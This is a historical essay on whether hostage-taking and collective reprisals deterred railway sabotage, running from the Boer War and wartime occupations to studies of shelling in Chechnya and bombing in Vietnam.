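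When hostages ride on a train, the attack itself endangers them, so saboteurs cannot hope that the army will relent, as they can with a threat of reprisals. Suppose saboteurs think there is a one-in-four chance that the army will shoot 40 villagers after an attack. They should expect an average of ten deaths. Putting ten hostages at the front of the train also leads to about ten expected deaths if a mine is almost certain to kill them. The assurance that civilians will be safe if nobody attacks is also simple in principle, because the hostages then get off unhurt. But hostages protect only the train they are on, not a bridge or an empty stretch of track at night.

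### Hostages on the trains

In France in 1870 and 1871, German armies made well-known residents of towns along the line ride on the locomotives, so that an attack would hurt the attackers' compatriots first. The German General Staff defended the practice in a 1902 handbook on the customs of land war, conceding that it was harsh but claiming that traffic had become safe wherever citizens travelled with the trains. The handbook gave no figures and did not establish whether the attackers had held back or the towns had watched the track more closely. The General Staff was also replying to foreign lawyers who had condemned the practice, so its claim is weak evidence.

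The British copied the idea during their 1899–1902 war against the two Boer republics in South Africa, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State. In June 1900 the British commander, Lord Roberts, authorised his railway staff to make residents of each district ride on trains passing through it, but withdrew the order within weeks. In August of the following year, the Timaru Herald (1901) reported a Cape Town newspaper's suggestion that every train in disaffected areas carry at least ten Boer prisoners, as German trains had carried French ones.

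Hansard (1902), the record of debates in the British Parliament, records that the MP Henry Wilson asked about Boer civilians whom the army had reportedly forced onto trains between Pretoria and Pietersburg in November and December 1901, and how many of them had died. The war secretary, St John Brodrick, replied that he had no information, declined to find out and left the matter to the general in command. Attacks on the railways became much rarer during 1901, but the army was also building lines of small forts, called blockhouses, along the tracks, and most of the fall probably came before the journeys Wilson asked about.

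The best evidence on whether train hostages worked comes from Palestine, where Arab rebels fought British rule from 1936 to 1939. In *When Palestinians Became Human Shields* (2021), the historian Charles Anderson traces how the British army came to use civilians as cover. The practice began with the defence of a building in September 1936, when rebels attacked Nablus and the local commander made the town's mayor, Sulayman Tuqan, spend the night on the roof of the army headquarters. The general in charge of Palestine reported that the rebels stopped attacking the building as soon as the mayor arrived. Early in 1938, troops forced villagers near Latrun, on the road from Jerusalem to the coast, to accompany patrols, and sniping there declined.

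The army began using hostages systematically that August, after mines had killed several soldiers and saboteurs had derailed six trains in a month. Prisoners rode ahead of road convoys in cars that soldiers called "minesweeping taxis". On the railways, they rode in special cars or trolleys in front of the trains. Some sang as loudly as they could, hoping the rebels would hear them and hold their fire.

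Anderson's figures cast doubt on a claim in the memoirs of Edward Keith-Roach, the district commissioner for Jerusalem, that the hostages had effectively ended railway sabotage. Sabotage was about three times as common in the second half of 1938 as in the first. Rebels made at least 31 attacks on transport in September, and at least 43 more from the end of that month through October, when they also laid 35 mines. They cut the railway to Egypt for over a week. The attacks eased only in November, after Britain had doubled its forces, started mass searches and banned motor travel without a military permit.

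Keith-Roach may still have been partly right. Most of these figures combine roads and railways across the whole country, so hostages could have protected some stretches of line while the rebels attacked others. He may also have been remembering 1939, when the army had many more men. Hostages could not prevent sabotage like that on the eve of the Second World War, when hundreds of people wrecked miles of track between Gaza and Rafah without needing to touch a train. The trolleys may have reduced attacks in some places, but they did not stop railway sabotage in Palestine.

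The method also helped the occupier disclaim responsibility for the deaths. Britain told the League of Nations that the people who laid the mines were to blame if hostages were harmed. The German authorities in France used similar reasoning in April 1942, after saboteurs derailed a train full of soldiers on leave at Airan, near Caen. Wanganui Chronicle's *Troop Train Smash* (1942) reports their announcement that fast trains reserved for the army would carry French civilians, so that anyone attacking the railway would endanger "the lives of his compatriots".

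There is little evidence that the Germans in France carried out this part of the announcement. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *French Hostages* (1942) printed an August message from Madrid, which repeated a report from Paris that saboteurs had blown up a train to Cherbourg with forty Frenchmen on board, killing ten of them. If the story is true, the hostages did not prevent the attack, but a third-hand wartime report is too unreliable to support a conclusion.

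There is better evidence from Greece that the practice existed, though not that it worked. The Germans caged Greek prisoners in wagons pushed ahead of locomotives, and a photograph held by Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme, an educational site about the Neuengamme concentration camp, shows hostages being used to shield a train. Constantine Vatikiotty, a former prisoner at the Haidari camp near Athens, described groups of fifty penned in open wagons in front of the engine. The Nuremberg Trials Project transcript of the Hostages Trial includes his statement and a defence lawyer's objection to its use against three of the generals.

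Vatikiotty gave no count of attacks, but his statement shows a weakness in the threat. All prisoners at Haidari were already hostages, and the Germans shot fifty of them for each German soldier killed. He put the number executed during his nine months there at about 2,000. A partisan who let a train pass might save the people in the front wagon that day, but the Germans could still shoot them the next week for an attack elsewhere. German reports of a growing threat to supply routes in Greece suggest that the cages did not make the railways secure.

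### Making residents answer for the line

Holding the people who live beside the track responsible for it is easier than carrying hostages on every train, which takes prisoners, guards and wagons. In 1900 the British issued a notice to the people of the Transvaal, printed in The Gazette, Britain's official journal. It promised to protect residents who stayed neutral, but made the residents of any locality answerable "in their persons and their property" for damage to the railway or telegraph nearby.

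Roberts made the threat more specific on 16 June 1900. He proclaimed that nobody could damage the line without the neighbours' knowledge, and that if it was damaged again, his troops would burn nearby houses and imprison the leading residents. In September he ordered them to burn the farm nearest to any attack on the railway and to clear every farm within ten miles of livestock and food.

The assumption about the neighbours was often wrong, or at least unhelpful. The saboteurs were mostly mounted Boer units, called commandos, which could cover long distances. According to Davitt's *Diary of the War*, in mid-June the Boer general Christiaan de Wet lured a British column north, then turned back and destroyed several miles of track. A family living beside the line might well have seen De Wet's men coming, but could hardly have stopped them.

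The British also failed to keep their promise of safety. The campaigner Emily Hobhouse, in *Homes Destroyed*, reproduces Roberts's first proclamation, of February 1900, which assured men who went home and lived quietly that they would not suffer for having fought. In March he let most fighters return to their farms if they swore to take no further part in the war. But the British had too few troops to hold the country, and commandos came back and called the men up again, as they had a legal right to do. When the British returned, they evicted these men's families and burned their houses as the homes of oath-breakers. They also punished people who had failed to report Boer fighters on their land, although these people had understood neutrality to mean helping neither side.

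The burning had started before any of these proclamations. The Boer presidents complained that British troops had burned or damaged 18 houses in one district in December 1899 and January 1900. By late April 1900 a newspaper correspondent was describing columns that burned practically everything along their road. A farmer who heard Roberts's railway proclamation in June therefore had good reason to doubt that his farm would be safe if no one attacked the railway.

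Attacks on the line continued through the second half of 1900, and many men who had gone home rejoined the commandos. Some had lost their houses and had little left to protect, while others had no choice because the commandos treated those who refused as traitors. It is hard to say how many belonged to each group. The threat to nearby farms did not make the railway safe, but it may have prevented some attacks.

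In November Roberts restricted farm burning, though damage to the railway remained one of the permitted reasons. Hobhouse, in *More Homes Destroyed*, records that Brodrick drew attention to these limits, but that a new wave of destruction began in January 1901. By then the aim had changed, and Roberts's successor, Lord Kitchener, was emptying whole districts so that the commandos could not feed themselves, and sending women and children to camps where many thousands died. The Boers gave up in May 1902, and their leaders cited the suffering of their families as one reason. This suggests that devastation on that scale helped to end the war, but it is little help in judging whether burning the nearest farm protects a railway.

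A regimental account by Sir N. M. Ritchie, quoted on the web page *Yes, the British government should be blamed*, describes how the British army in Palestine responded when mines kept exploding under the pilot trolleys that ran ahead of trains. The army made certain villages responsible for the line, and each had to provide hostages from its leading families to ride on the front of the trolleys. This threat was more carefully designed than Roberts's because the rebels' mines would directly endanger people with influence in villages close enough to watch the track. Ritchie's regiment arrived in September 1938, shortly before the army's huge reinforcement, so it would be hard to credit any later fall in attacks to the hostages.

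The Germans more often made residents stand guard, as they did at Stavanger, and Terboven wanted to extend the practice in 1945. In France the authorities ordered local men to patrol the track, usually without weapons. These guards might raise the alarm, but they had little reason to fight armed saboteurs and might sympathise with them. Attacks on French railways rose from 30 to 100 a month in the summer of 1943, according to Wer ist Walter, a project on resistance in wartime Europe. The patrols did not stop this increase, although there might have been even more attacks without them.

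Forced guards and labourers are useful to the occupier in a way that hostages are not. Their usefulness may have given them some protection, since Zhukov found that there were fewer killings in Belarus after partisans attacked the railways.

### Shooting people after an attack

German executions for railway sabotage in France began on a small scale. On 24 September 1941 the Germans shot two prisoners, both described as Communists, for five acts of sabotage in eastern France. One of these acts had derailed a troop train and injured eleven people. Poulhès records that the Germans published the two men's names, homes and reasons for arrest, so people could at least connect the punishment with the offence.

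The Germans made a much larger threat after the derailment at Airan, the first of the two Moult-Argences attacks mentioned earlier, because it killed 28 soldiers. Besides promising to put civilians on trains, they imposed a curfew from 7.30 in the evening throughout the department of Calvados. They ordered the immediate execution of 30 people, and promised to shoot 80 more and send 1,000 to labour camps if nobody identified the saboteurs within three days. A fortnight later they shot 24 people, less than a quarter of the 110 they had said they would execute.

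Saboteurs attacked the same line again the next day, killing ten more German soldiers, according to Chemins de mémoire, a French government history site. The saboteurs may not have heard about the 24 deaths, but the threat had been on the radio and did not deter them. The Germans shot another 28 prisoners and arrested 120 people in Calvados, deporting 80 of them to Auschwitz in July. Poulhès lists no further executions for attacks at this spot in May. If the attacks there did stop, the arrests could explain it just as well as the executions could.

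Sabotage of all kinds in France later rose from an average of 60 acts a month in 1942 to 513 in the second half of 1943 and 1,080 in early 1944. The Germans had almost stopped shooting hostages by the autumn of 1942, but the resistance also gained recruits and explosives over the same period, so the rise doesn't show whether the shootings had deterred sabotage.

On 7 August 1942, a Communist group in the Netherlands planted a bomb on a railway line in Rotterdam to hit a train carrying German soldiers on leave. A railwayman set it off by accident and was seriously injured, but the train escaped damage. The Germans, who already held many prominent Dutchmen as hostages, offered a reward of 100,000 guilders and threatened to shoot some of the hostages if the culprits did not come forward. Nobody did, and on 15 August the Germans shot five hostages, including a shipping director, a lawyer and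 two noblemen.

The executions were a poor threat against Communists, who had no particular attachment to the shipping directors and noblemen chosen as victims. Killing such men could have turned respectable opinion against sabotage, but it caused widespread anger at the Germans. The reward and the five executions failed to break up the group, which survived until October, when the police happened to arrest its leader, Sally Dormits, for stealing a handbag. Dormits shot himself, and papers in his possession led the police to many of the other members.

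In April 1944, soldiers from a train that saboteurs had derailed at Ascq, near Lille, almost immediately started a massacre that killed 86 people. No such reprisal had been announced beforehand, so the saboteurs had no specific warning that an explosion would have this result. Railway sabotage in France peaked two months later, as the Allies landed in Normandy. The massacre may have frightened people living near Lille, but it did not deter railway saboteurs in the country as a whole.

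German police shot prisoners at Dronrijp, in the northern Netherlands, too late in the war to deter much sabotage. On the night of 9 April 1945, with Canadian troops approaching, a resistance group loosened 75 metres of track near the town. The national resistance organisation had ordered it to stop German troops from escaping. A German military train with 26 wagons derailed there the next night, causing a lot of damage but no injuries. The German security police demanded the execution of 20 prisoners, and on 11 April they brought 14 from the nearby city of Leeuwarden and shot them beside a bridge. One, Gerard de Jong, survived by pretending to be dead.

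Eleven of the thirteen dead belonged to the resistance, so other resisters had strong personal reasons to care about them. But the Germans had only days left in the area, and delaying their retreat mattered more to the resistance then than at almost any earlier point in the war. The Canadians arrived within the week, so a lull in sabotage after the shooting would not show that it had deterred anyone. The execution looks more like revenge than an attempt to protect the line.

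### The Dutch railway strike

The largest railway-related threat against civilians followed a strike. On 17 September 1944, as Allied airborne troops landed around Arnhem, the Dutch government in London told railway workers by radio to stop work. About 30,000 did, and most went into hiding. The strike left the railways undamaged but deprived the Germans of the people who ran them.

Seyss-Inquart, the German governor, responded by banning food shipments from the farming provinces of the north and east to the western cities, where several million people lived. He warned senior Dutch officials that famine would follow if the strike continued, and wanted them to call for a return to work, but they refused. The Germans meanwhile brought in their own railwaymen and kept military trains running, so the strike hindered them less than the Dutch government in London had hoped.

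The ban lasted about six weeks before Seyss-Inquart eased it in early November. By then the west had used up much of its reserves, and other problems prevented a recovery. The Allies had liberated the southern coalfields, which cut off the fuel supply to the rest of the country. The Germans had seized many barges and lorries, and around the turn of the year the canals froze. About 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. Historians disagree about how many of these deaths the ban caused. The strike also contributed, because it stopped the trains that normally carried food and coal. The ban seems to have made the famine worse without being its only cause, or perhaps even its main one.

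The ban failed to force the strikers back to work, and the strike continued until the German surrender in May 1945. This was partly because the strikers and the hungry were mostly different people. The resistance paid the strikers' wages while they were in hiding, and the government in London, which could have ended the strike, was not short of food. But many strikers had families in the western cities, so indifference to the hunger cannot be the whole explanation.

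Seyss-Inquart also had little to offer in return for ending the strike. A railwayman who came out of hiding risked arrest or deportation to Germany, and his train would have carried German troops and drawn Allied air attacks. Once the Germans had eased the ban, going back to work would no longer have brought even a promise of food shipments. By January they could not have kept such a promise in full, because the barges were stuck in the ice.

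The occupier also has to keep choosing to enforce an embargo, whereas a hostage on a train can die without any further decision by the occupier if saboteurs derail it. Each week of hunger increased the risk of disorder and disease among the people behind the German front, which gave Seyss-Inquart his own reasons to give way first.

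## How did saboteurs adapt to the threat of reprisals?

Saboteurs who feared reprisals often changed their methods instead of giving up. They could make an attack look like the work of foreign soldiers, make damage look like an accident, or choose a target far from any village. In Warsaw the resistance killed the man ordering the reprisals. The fullest example is the campaign against heavy water in Norway, where saboteurs took great care to protect local people in 1943 and knowingly put them in danger a year later.

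### British uniforms at Vemork

The Vemork plant, near Rjukan in southern Norway, was the only plant in the world that made heavy water in any quantity. Heavy water slows neutrons in a nuclear reactor, and a reactor can produce plutonium for a bomb, as PBS's *Hitler's Sunken Secret* (2005) explains. The Germans increased production after they occupied Norway, and the British feared that Germany was building an atomic bomb.

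American commanders wanted to bomb the plant in early 1942. Leif Tronstad, a Norwegian chemist who had helped design it and now planned sabotage from London, objected that bombs would kill many civilians and probably miss, according to National Geographic (2016). The essential equipment was in the basement of a huge concrete building. A small team on foot could reach it without endangering the town, as long as the Germans did not retaliate against the residents.

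A first attempt to sabotage Vemork failed in November 1942 when two gliders carrying British soldiers crashed. The Germans killed the survivors under the Commando Order and found papers identifying the target. Helberg's *The Vemork Action*, a memoir by one of the later raiders, describes how the Germans then searched every house in Rjukan and arrested many people in the district.

Nine Norwegians trained by SOE tried again on the night of 27 February 1943. Desplat's *Audacious Raids* (2020) says they wore British uniforms in the hope that the Germans would blame Britain and spare the local population. They also left a British machine gun behind, and PBS notes that at least two of them deliberately displayed their British stripes inside the factory. But one report said they had spoken to the workers in perfect Norwegian, which would have weakened the disguise. According to the magazine site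 HistoryNet, the men also wore uniforms because they had not heard of the Commando Order and thought the Germans would treat them as prisoners of war if caught.

*The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) reports that the explosion killed nobody and stopped production for five months. General Nikolaus von Falkenhorst, who commanded the German troops in Norway, visited the plant and immediately attributed the raid to men from Britain. He called it the most splendid coup he had seen in the war. Popular accounts say that the police had seized hostages in Rjukan and that Falkenhorst had them released because he regarded the raid as a military operation. That would fit his view of the raid, but it is less certain than the rest of the story.

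The uniforms and the gun may have helped to protect Rjukan, but Falkenhorst would probably have suspected Britain anyway, because British soldiers had tried to reach the same plant three months earlier. The raiders had also mostly lived in isolated mountain huts, so the Germans had no village like Telavåg to punish for sheltering them. Such a disguise can work only against an occupier that cares who was responsible, but on Crete in 1942 the Germans shot 50 local hostages after Allied raiding parties destroyed aircraft.

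People in the region still faced some punishment. Helberg records that the Germans closed the Hardanger plateau, the wilderness north-west of Rjukan, until the end of the war, and burned and looted cabins there. A wartime newspaper report, *HUNS NERVOUS*, linked the closure to paratroop activity in the area. Closing the plateau also made it harder for saboteurs to hide, so it was partly an ordinary security measure.

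When production resumed, SOE judged another raid too risky because the plant was now much better guarded and defended. In November 1943, 173 American bombers attacked instead. They barely damaged the heavy-water equipment, as Tronstad had predicted, and killed 21 Norwegians. The raiders' care for civilians had therefore protected the town for only nine months. However, the bombing did persuade the Germans to stop production and move their remaining stock to Germany.

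### The passengers on the *Hydro*

In late January 1944 London asked Einar Skinnarland, an SOE agent hiding in the mountains above Rjukan, whether he could stop the transport. Tyson's *See the Spy Messages* reproduces the exchange that followed. The barrels would travel by train to Lake Tinn and cross it on the *Hydro*, a ferry that also carried ordinary passengers. Sinking the ferry in deep water seemed the surest way to keep the barrels from being recovered.

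Skinnarland and the other men were local, and some of the passengers were likely to be their friends or neighbours. Skinnarland told London that the men doubted whether the result was "worth the reprisals which must be reckoned on". They could not judge how important the operation was, so they asked for an answer that evening if possible. Tronstad replied the same day that destroying the heavy water was very important, and that he hoped it could be done "without too great misfortune". According to PBS, the Allied command considered the probable deaths, both on the lake and in reprisals, regrettable but necessary.

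The saboteur Knut Lier-Hansen later remembered the answer as an order to go ahead regardless of the loss of life, which is harsher than the telegram's actual wording. On the night of 19 February he and two others slipped aboard the ferry and hid a time bomb in the bottom. A watchman caught them but let them go. The bomb went off the next morning, when the ferry was over the deepest part of the lake.

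The sabotage killed 14 Norwegians and four German soldiers, according to Njølstad and colleagues. HistoryNet also gives 18 dead but counts nine of them as German soldiers. The Norwegian historians' breakdown is better supported, since PBS also reports that 14 local people drowned. HistoryNet describes a more intensive Gestapo hunt for Milorg members afterwards but mentions no reprisal against Rjukan, so the sabotage itself seems to have killed more local people than any punishment for it.

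The ferry passengers were in much the same position as the hostages whom occupiers put on trains, except that nobody had put them aboard as a shield. The saboteurs plainly cared about the passengers and knew that their bomb would probably kill civilians, but they went ahead because they thought they might be stopping an atomic bomb. In the earlier formula, that made the value of the attack (V) so large that hardly any number of bystanders could outweigh it.

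By asking London, the local men also passed the decision to people less exposed to its consequences. London had overruled local pleas before, when Czech resistance leaders asked it to cancel the attack on Heydrich. A threat against villagers is weaker when the person deciding is in another country. But Tronstad knew Rjukan and had earlier argued against bombing it.

### Accidents, empty places and outsiders

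An occupier may not retaliate if it does not realise it has been attacked. Jomar Brun, the engineer in charge of heavy-water production at Vemork, secretly added cod-liver oil to the equipment before he escaped to Britain in the autumn of 1942. The oil caused foaming that interrupted production but looked like a technical fault. However, the damage had to be small enough to be believable. The cells recovered quickly from the oil, whereas the explosives of February 1943 stopped production for months.

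Dutch Paris Blog describes how some resisters who had to use explosives planned their attacks for uninhabited places. John Weidner, who led an escape line between the Netherlands and Spain, was once on a train that resisters blew up far from any town. The Germans had no obvious village to burn in reprisal. But help took a long time to reach the injured passengers, so the risk to civilians had partly moved from people living near the tracks to people on the train. An occupier could also take its victims from somewhere else, as the Germans did when they shot hostages from Kragujevac for fighting nearly 40 kilometres away.

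Using outsiders to carry out an attack gave local people a better claim to innocence. On the night of 25 November 1942, a British SOE team and about 150 Greek guerrillas from two rival movements attacked the Gorgopotamos viaduct in central Greece. The guerrillas overpowered the Italian garrison while the British placed the explosives, and the attack cut the railway from Athens to Salonica for several weeks. The Italians still shot more than a dozen Greeks in reprisal. They may have reasoned, correctly, that the British had needed local help, or they may have wanted to punish whoever was within reach.

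Using outsiders could protect local people, but it also made attacks easier for the attackers to justify, because they did not have to live with the consequences and could give less weight to local people's lives. Dutch Paris Blog contrasts resisters who had to think about the future of their own small community with men who came to a French city, shot an officer and left local people to face the firing squad. The killing of Karl Hotz in Nantes fits this description.

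Savage reprisals for guerrilla fighting near Huciska in the spring of 1940 led Polish leaders to turn from open attacks towards intelligence, sabotage, killing informers and Gestapo agents, and preparing for a later uprising, as Porter describes. Some of these activities were less likely to provoke a massacre, but killing Gestapo agents was not, and by 1943 the resistance was doing so in response to German terror.

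### Counter-threats in Warsaw

Franz Kutschera became SS and police commander in Warsaw in September 1943. In mid-October his men began seizing people in the streets, sometimes several times a day, and holding many as hostages. On 15 October the Germans announced over loudspeakers that they would shoot ten Poles for every German injured, and that the shootings would take place on the same day and at the scene of the attack. They read out the names of 60 hostages who would die first. The next day the police shot 20 prisoners on a street in the south of the city.

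The announcements described the hostages as people whom the Germans had intended to pardon, implying that cooperation could save the next group. But ordinary residents could do little to stay off the lists, because the police rounded up whoever was on a given street or tram. Over four months the Germans killed about 5,000 people in Warsaw, at least 1,200 of them in the street. They shot most of the others in secret in the ruins of the ghetto.

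At first this terror had some of the effect Kutschera wanted. Residents stayed indoors, and the diarist Ludwik Landau noted quite widespread dissatisfaction with all fighting against the Germans. In December the underground civil administration warned the government in exile that people were beginning to question its whole strategy of resistance. Yet Landau also wrote that fighting no longer seemed especially dangerous, because everyone was at risk whatever they did. In the formula's terms, q0 had risen close to q1.

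Ludwig Fischer, the German governor of the district, reported that killings had fallen from 78 in October to 15 in November. In his next report, he listed 50 Germans killed in December and five in January, and credited Kutschera's methods, which the two men had worked on together. The reports may not count the same kinds of killing, and the high December figure makes it hard to see a steady decline.

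There is better evidence that the reprisals affected the Home Army, the main Polish resistance force. On 2 December its men attacked police cars on Puławska Street, and the next day the Germans shot more than 100 hostages there. A few days later the Home Army's Warsaw commander ordered a halt to attacks on the city's German police. The timing suggests that the shootings influenced him. However, the Home Army kept attacking trains outside the city, including one near Celestynów on the night of 11 December. On 14 December the Germans took about 300 prisoners out to be shot in reprisal for that attack and the killing of a German housing official.

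The resistance had sentenced Kutschera to death, and on 1 February 1944 a Home Army unit shot him in central Warsaw. The next day the Germans killed 300 hostages in reprisal, 100 of them near the scene. They also fined Warsaw and the surrounding area 100 million zlotys, brought the curfew forward and arrested nearly 1,800 people within six days. But under Kutschera the Germans had already been killing some 270 to 300 people in the city each week, roughly as many as they killed on 2 February, so the Home Army had less to lose by attacking him than it would have had in a city where the Germans were killing fewer people.

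The last street execution took place on 15 February, two weeks after Kutschera's death. His successor, Paul Otto Geibel, did not resume street executions. Killing Kutschera may have taught German officials that ordering such executions put their own lives in danger. Most resistance movements could not threaten the person who chose the policy this directly.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. Some German officials already worried that the terror would reduce output in the city's factories. Crowds had been leaving flowers and candles where hostages had died, and the head of propaganda in central Poland had suggested moving executions to isolated places. Geibel later told a Polish prosecutor that the local police had opposed the street executions and that the idea had come from Berlin. He had good reason to distance himself from them, but if he was telling the truth, a change of commander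 might have been enough.

Mass executions also continued in the ghetto ruins. Hiding the shootings would not have helped Geibel much if he had mainly feared for his own life, because Home Army informants in the prison counted the people taken away to die. Killing Kutschera probably helped to end the public executions, but the Germans continued to kill hostages.

### Who stops first?

The selection effect described for Norway follows from differences in how much resisters care about bystanders. Suppose two groups each value an attack at 20 and expect a personal punishment worth 5. The Germans threaten 100 bystanders, and an attack raises each one's chance of dying by 0.5. The first group gives each bystander's life a weight of 0.5, so it counts the expected harm as 5 + (100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30. This exceeds the attack's value of 20, so the group holds back. The second group gives each life a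 weight of only 0.1, which reduces the expected harm to 5 + (100 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 10, so it attacks.

The occupier now faces only the second group. Doubling the number of hostages raises that group's total to 15, which is still too low. To stop the group, the occupier would need to threaten more than 300 people. If the group also expects a massacre to bring in recruits, the threat may even encourage sabotage.

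Total sabotage can still fall. If the first group was planning half of the attacks, the threat prevents that half. A commander could then correctly report that reprisals were working, but further reprisals would probably achieve much less. The occupier would also have frightened away the opponents most willing to restrain others.

In several countries, Communist resisters attacked while others held back. Milorg waited while Norwegian Communists bombed trains, Mihailović's Chetniks held back longer than Tito's Partisans, and French Communists ignored de Gaulle's request for a pause in killings. But competition with the Communists helped push both Milorg and Mihailović into attacking. There is also some evidence that certain resisters welcomed reprisals, such as a party official's remark to the villagers of Malandreni that burned villages joined the partisans.

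But all three comparisons are between Communists and a more conservative movement, and the Communists may simply have valued the attacks more once Germany had invaded the Soviet Union. The Home Army doesn't fit the selection effect well, because it was not Communist, was loyal to the exiled government and kept attacking throughout the executions in Warsaw. The men who sank the *Hydro* also went ahead, despite agonising over civilian deaths. Reprisals probably do filter out cautious resisters, but that doesn't mean everyone who continues is indifferent to the victims.

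### The argument among resisters

Resisters who opposed sabotage argued that the people who would suffer the reprisals had not agreed to the risk. Many civilians felt the same early in the war. The historian Halik Kochanski, quoted by Porter, writes that people at first saw resisters as "reckless adventurers" who sometimes endangered their compatriots for acts of doubtful value. On this view, cutting a cable that the Germans could repair in a day was hard to justify if ten people might be killed in reprisal.

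Those who favoured attacks replied that the Germans were responsible for the people they chose to shoot, and that if resisters gave in to every threat, the occupier could protect itself by taking more hostages. They also argued that people would die if resisters waited, because the Germans were already killing and deporting people and a longer war would give them time to kill more. Dutch Paris Blog suggests that by 1944 most civilians would have preferred disrupted trains to an endless occupation, though it gives no survey or other evidence.

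The Germans were to blame for the people they killed in reprisals, but a saboteur who knew that 50 people would probably die still had to decide whether the attack was worth their deaths. The two sides of this debate often disagreed less about the value of a life than about what an attack would achieve, which most local groups had no way of knowing.

Skinnarland's group recognised this and asked London, which turned out to be badly informed. According to a PBS documentary, the barrels on the *Hydro* contained the equivalent of about half a ton of pure heavy water, while a single reactor needed about five tons. The Germans had also given up on building a bomb by the autumn of 1942, before any of the Allied operations against Vemork. The documentary concludes that the local men's doubts were justified and that the Allies might not have sunk the ferry if they had known.

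In Njølstad and colleagues, the historian Ole Kristian Grimnes accepts that the operations had only a limited effect on German nuclear research, but argues that people should judge them by what the Allies could know during the war. That is a fair defence of the saboteurs, who had questioned the order and could not check the answer, but a weaker one of Allied intelligence. Dave Wark, the physicist who tested a barrel recovered from the lake, told PBS that German scientists had talked about their work to journalists in cafés, and that the Allies had made little effort to find out more.

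## What do studies of later wars show about collective punishment?

Studies of later wars give conflicting answers. Chechen rebels attacked less often around villages that Russian artillery had shelled, but American bombing in Vietnam strengthened the insurgents. The researchers had records detailed enough to compare hundreds or thousands of places over time, which historians of the German occupation have rarely had. But most of the studies measured the effects of shelling, bombing or accidental killing, not of threats to punish bystanders for someone else's attack. They also counted attacks on people far more often than sabotage.

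### Random shelling in Chechnya

The best evidence that indiscriminate violence can reduce attacks is in Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009). Lyall starts with an example from the German occupation, when German troops razed the Russian village of Liakhovo with tanks after partisans destroyed a German convoy nearby. The number of partisan bands in the region then rose from 39 to 74. The historian Alexander Hill found that the partisans had only split their existing bands in two, because German violence had made large groups too dangerous, so the higher count was not evidence of a backlash. Hill thinks repression held down partisan attacks in the region until the autumn of 1943.

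To avoid mistakes like this, Lyall looked for violence that hit villages almost at random. During Russia's second war in Chechnya, artillery at two bases, Shali and Khankala, fired on towns and villages up to 30 kilometres away. Lyall found reports of 159 strikes between June 2000 and December 2005. The strikes hit 73 of the 147 places within range and killed at least 265 people.

Gunners at Shali fired 71 per cent of the strikes. They followed a standard Russian practice called "harassment and interdiction", firing at random times and for random periods, without any sign of an enemy, so that rebels could never move around safely. Lyall attributes most of the shelling from Khankala to drunkenness and accidents. One Russian commander said that soldiers there "get drunk as pigs, lob out a few shells, claim combat pay" and start drinking again.

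Armies usually punish places where they already expect trouble, but random fire largely removes this problem. Lyall checked whether features such as population, poverty and altitude could predict which places the guns hit, and none did much better than chance.

The gunners might still have known something about the villages that these features did not capture. Lyall therefore paired each shelled village with a similar one that had not been shelled, taking account of recent rebel attacks and Russian search operations. For example, he paired Sharo-Argun, a village of 540 people shelled in June 2005, with Guni, which had 710 people. Rebels had attacked neither village in the previous 90 days.

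In the 90 days after a strike, the average number of rebel attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the matched villages. The drop in the shelled villages was larger by about half an attack per village, or 24 per cent of the earlier level. Across all the strikes, this amounts to about 81 fewer attacks, with a plausible range of 28 to 136.

The rebels do not seem to have moved their attacks to neighbouring villages. Lyall found no significant difference in attacks between villages next to shelled ones and villages next to unshelled ones. A working paper that preceded the article, also called *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, reported less violence across the shelled villages' districts too.

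### Was it fear?

The evidence that attacks fell is fairly convincing, but it is much less clear that the shelling deterred anyone. A village that kept the rebels out faced about the same risk from random fire as one that sheltered them, so q0 in the earlier formula was almost equal to q1, and concern for the villagers should not have held the rebels back.

Lyall suggests that villagers blamed the rebels for the shelling anyway and pressed them to stop attacking. This is plausible in Chechnya, where most rebel groups were small, belonged to a particular village and depended on its support. But Lyall had no detailed records of who joined the rebels, who left them or who asked them to stop.

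Shelling can also reduce attacks without changing anyone's mind. It can kill fighters, but the strikes killed fewer than two people each on average, so deaths alone probably cannot explain the fall in attacks. It can drive away the families who feed and hide the rebels. It can make movement dangerous, which was the official purpose of the fire from Shali. Unexploded shells littered the forests so badly that aid agencies sent firewood to four heavily wooded districts within the base's range. Rebels who could no longer cross the woods safely might attack less often even if they were as determined as before.

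Attacks fell more after strikes that killed or wounded people than after strikes that hurt nobody. This counts against the idea that deaths provoke immediate revenge, but it is consistent with both fear and an inability to attack. Some of the fall may also reflect unreported attacks, because Lyall relied on news and human rights reports, and a shelled village might have had fewer people left to report an attack.

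Lyall warns against extending the result beyond 90 days or using it to explain who wins wars. He also could not compare shelling with efforts to win people over, because the Russian army made none.

### Bombing in Vietnam

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, compared many more places, over 10,000 hamlets in South Vietnam in the second half of 1969, and reached the opposite conclusion. American advisers had graded each hamlet for security, and the researchers used the grades to place it on a five-point scale from full government control to full control by the Vietcong, the Communist insurgents. They counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one air strike hit within two kilometres of its centre.

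American aircraft bombed hamlets under full Vietcong control about ten times as often as those under full government control. A simple comparison would therefore have shown the Vietcong doing well in bombed hamlets even if the bombing had no effect. To reduce this problem, the researchers grouped hamlets by who controlled them in July, then compared those bombed in September with the rest. Of the hamlets fully under Vietcong control in July, 74 per cent of the bombed ones were still fully under Vietcong control in December, compared with 51 per cent of the others. Where the Vietcong had moderate control in July, about half of the unbombed hamlets had become contested or moved to government control by December, compared with 39 per cent of the bombed ones.

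Pilots may still have bombed the hamlets where the government was about to lose ground anyway. Kocher and colleagues tried to rule this out by using control of the hamlets in July and August to predict the bombing in September, and estimating the effect of the predicted bombing. This works only if, after allowing for control in September, control in July and August affected control in December only through the bombing. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) think this assumption is unlikely to hold.

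Dell and Querubin used a better method, based on a quirk in how the Americans chose targets. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded it to the nearest whole number. Planners saw only the rounded number and used it in allocating air strikes. A hamlet that scored 2.49 would appear as a 2 and one that scored 2.51 as a 3, although there was almost no difference between them. Hamlets just below a cut-off received more bombing than those just above it.

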